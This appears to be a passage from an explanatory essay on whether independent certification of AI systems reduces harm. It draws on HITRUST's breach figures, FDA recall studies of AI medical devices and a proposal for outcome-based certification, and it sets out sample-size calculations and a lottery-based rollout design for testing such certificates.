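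HITRUST, a private American certifier that also offers an assessment for AI, makes a bolder claim. Its *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) describes its programme as the only one of its kind with "statistically proven outcomes". According to a HITRUST press release, 99.62% of certified environments had no breach. A HITRUST infographic compares a breach rate below 1% with a survey by the insurer Munich Re in which more than 40% of organisations reported a breach.

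But an "environment" may be only one part of a company's computer systems, while the survey asked about whole organisations. A company with 50 separate systems and a breach in one of them would count as breached in the survey, even though 98% of its systems were unaffected. The comparison can't establish that certification caused the difference, though HITRUST's own figure may well be accurate. The figures also cover security breaches in general, not mistakes by AI.

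### Recalls of medical AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise these devices before they go on sale. Nearly all of them go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route doesn't require the maker to test the device prospectively on people.

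Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The recalled devices averaged three events each, so a few products could strongly influence these percentages.

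Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if makers recalled 4% of the validated devices, they would recall about 10% of the others. This estimate adjusts for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Large companies may also sell more devices and have more staff to investigate complaints, so faults in their devices could be more likely to be found.

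A later study makes the link with validation look weaker. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by the end of August 2024. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, a threefold difference. But the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. If makers of devices with hardware also report fewer clinical studies, part of the threefold difference comes from the hardware. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this.

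Ren and colleagues modeled the risk of medical device recalls using more than 30 factors, including whether the device had a clinical study. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a clinical study and 4.9% if there wasn't. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1.6% to 16.8%. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, the estimated risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

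But this adjustment may have gone too far, because the model also controlled for problems that users and makers reported after launch. Suppose a company skips clinical testing, doctors misuse the device in ways that testing would have revealed, and the company recalls it. Controlling for reports of misuse would then understate how much the lack of testing contributed to the recall. The statistical method also shrinks weak associations towards zero, which is a sensible precaution with only 43 recalled devices. The true effect could lie between the two studies' estimates.

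Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. They are mostly voluntary, so a conscientious company may recall a device over a minor fault that another company ignores. A recall may mean a software correction rather than the removal of the product, and Lee and colleagues could not count updates that the maker didn't label as recalls. Neither study counted injured patients, and a device that misses tumours would not be recalled for it if nobody noticed.

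Authorisation also differs from voluntary certification. These studies can't establish whether authorisation makes devices safer, because every device in them had passed the FDA's process and there was no unauthorised group for comparison. They are more useful for deciding what a certificate should require. Lee and colleagues propose prospective testing, or clearances that lapse unless the maker provides confirming data. A certifier could adopt either rule, though the evidence that doing so would reduce recalls is only suggestive.

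### The case for certifying outcomes

Research on AI assurance itself has hardly examined whether it reduces harm. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. The paper tests its own assurance framework on two real systems and through interviews with experts. This can show whether a framework helps people find problems, but two systems are far too few to show whether it prevents incidents.

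Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that certifiers are examining the wrong thing. They use "responsible AI" for a company's internal processes and "trustworthy AI" for real-world results that outsiders can verify. They compared ten laws, standards, labels and tools, and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001 got their top rating for assurance and none for evidence of impact. A system could satisfy that standard, the EU's AI Act and the main American framework for AI risk without benefiting anyone.

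They propose certificates based on outcomes. Assessors would examine the system in use, including the people and procedures around it, and keep doing so after launch. They would measure benefits as well as harms. An institution independent of the AI industry would run the scheme, and buyers could compare its results across products.

The certificate would have several levels. For the hospital's program, the entry level might rest on error rates and incident records, while a higher level might require evidence that doctors made fewer prescribing mistakes than with the old way of preparing summaries. Papakonstantinou and colleagues take this idea partly from medicine, which ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials, and partly from LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings.

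LEED is a more awkward model for AI certification than those who propose it acknowledge. Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009) found that 100 LEED buildings used, on average, 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area than conventional ones. But 28% to 35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts, and a building's certification level had little to do with how much energy it used. Because points for design features had not reliably led to savings, the study supports the argument for measuring outcomes, but it also suggests that levels alone don't make a certificate informative.

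According to the proposal, certification is feasible because leading AI companies already produce most of the evidence, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and certifiers only need to standardise and verify it. That may be enough for the entry level. But most of this evidence describes what a model does, which the paper itself distinguishes from what happens to people. If a model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary, for example, the vendor's logs contain the summary but the hospital has the record of the patient's reaction, and somebody would have to connect the two.

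Outcomes also depend on who uses the product. If pharmacists at one hospital catch nine out of ten allergies the program misses and pharmacists at another catch none, the same program will cause ten times as much harm at the second hospital. A vendor could improve its rating by selling only to careful hospitals. Certifiers would have to adjust for such differences. A new product would also have no outcomes to certify.

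Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that buyers may ignore the certificate and choose on price or convenience. They therefore want it to count in purchasing rules and in the decisions of insurers and investors, and note that SOC 2 reports became almost compulsory because large customers demanded them. The allegations against Delve illustrate what can happen when customers demand a report but seldom read it. Outcome-based certification would be better than certifying paperwork if certifiers could get the data. But the case for it rests on analogies with other industries, and it has no results of its own yet.

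### Why direct evidence is hard to get

Even with good data, researchers would need a great many AI systems to find out whether certification reduces serious incidents. Suppose that 2% of uncertified systems have a serious incident in a year, and certification lowers this to 1.5%. If there are n systems in each group and p is the average of the two rates, the difference between the groups varies by chance with a standard error of about

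√(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true difference, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16:

n = 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is 0.0175 and d is 0.005, so the study needs about 11,000 systems per group. In groups of that size, we would expect 220 incidents without certification and 165 with it. The table gives the numbers for some other rates.

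| Yearly incident rate without certification | Rate with certification | Systems needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | About 920 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,400 |
| 2% | 1.5% | About 11,000 |
| 2% | 1.6% | About 18,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | About 112,000 |

The assumed reduction in the fourth row is 20%, the same as the estimate for OHSAS 18001. Viswanathan and colleagues needed far fewer workplaces because injuries are common, and one workplace may have dozens. By comparison, Lee and colleagues studied all 950 AI devices that were on the FDA's list after nearly three decades of authorisations.

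A small study that finds no effect would therefore be weak evidence that certification doesn't work. With 500 systems per group, we would expect 10 incidents in one and 7 or 8 in the other, a difference that could easily disappear or reverse by chance. A longer study would need fewer systems. Over five years, about 9.6% of the uncertified systems and 7.3% of the certified ones would have at least one incident, and about 2,300 systems per group would be enough to detect the difference. But few AI products stay the same for five years, so by the end the study might be comparing systems that nobody had certified in their current form.

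### A study that could work

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by counting errors that are more common than serious incidents, and by studying a certificate as it is introduced. Suppose a national health service decides that its 120 hospitals may use only certified note-summarising programs. Certifiers can't assess every vendor at once, so the rule takes effect at 40 hospitals a year, in an order drawn by lottery. In the first year, the other 80 hospitals serve as the comparison group. The lottery ensures that keen hospitals are no more likely than reluctant ones to go first. The rule covers every hospital by the third year, which should make the lottery easier to accept than a trial that permanently excluded some hospitals.

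All 120 hospitals would have to report serious incidents, starting at least a year before the rule began. If only certified vendors had to report, certification would seem to cause incidents. Even if every vendor had the same duty to report, a certified vendor may become better at noticing its own failures, so reports could rise while harm falls.

For this reason, nurses who don't know which hospitals are under the rule should also compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' records. At 500 summaries per hospital, they would check 60,000 a year. At three minutes each, that is 3,000 hours of work, or roughly two full-time nurses. If the errors were independent, one year's checks would very probably detect a fall in missed allergies from 1% to 0.7%. But hospitals that use the same program will tend to have the same errors, so the study would also need many different programs.

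To find out whether the rule protects patients, researchers should compare hospitals by when the rule reached them, not by whether their programs are certified. Some vendors will fail, and their customers will switch to better programs, which will make patients safer even if certification has not improved any program. Tracking each vendor's error rate before and after its assessment would show whether the programs themselves improved. The nurses should also check programs that failed certification, because the certificate helps buyers choose only if those programs are worse than the certified ones.

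Without a lottery, researchers could still use the fact that vendors get certified at different times. Vendors that will be certified next year are a better comparison group than vendors that never apply, because they too have chosen to seek a certificate. Researchers should not use already certified vendors as the comparison group, because if those vendors are still improving, a newly certified vendor that improves at the same rate will seem to have gained nothing from certification.

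Any of these designs requires incident reports that cover both certified and uncertified systems, and few places have them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures like those for aviation and medicines, and that the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to substitute for one. They expected the EU's reporting duties for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk rules.

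Connecticut could begin sooner. In June 2026 its governor, Ned Lamont, signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals. If more developers apply than these organisations can assess, the state could choose by lottery who goes first and require incident reports from all applicants.
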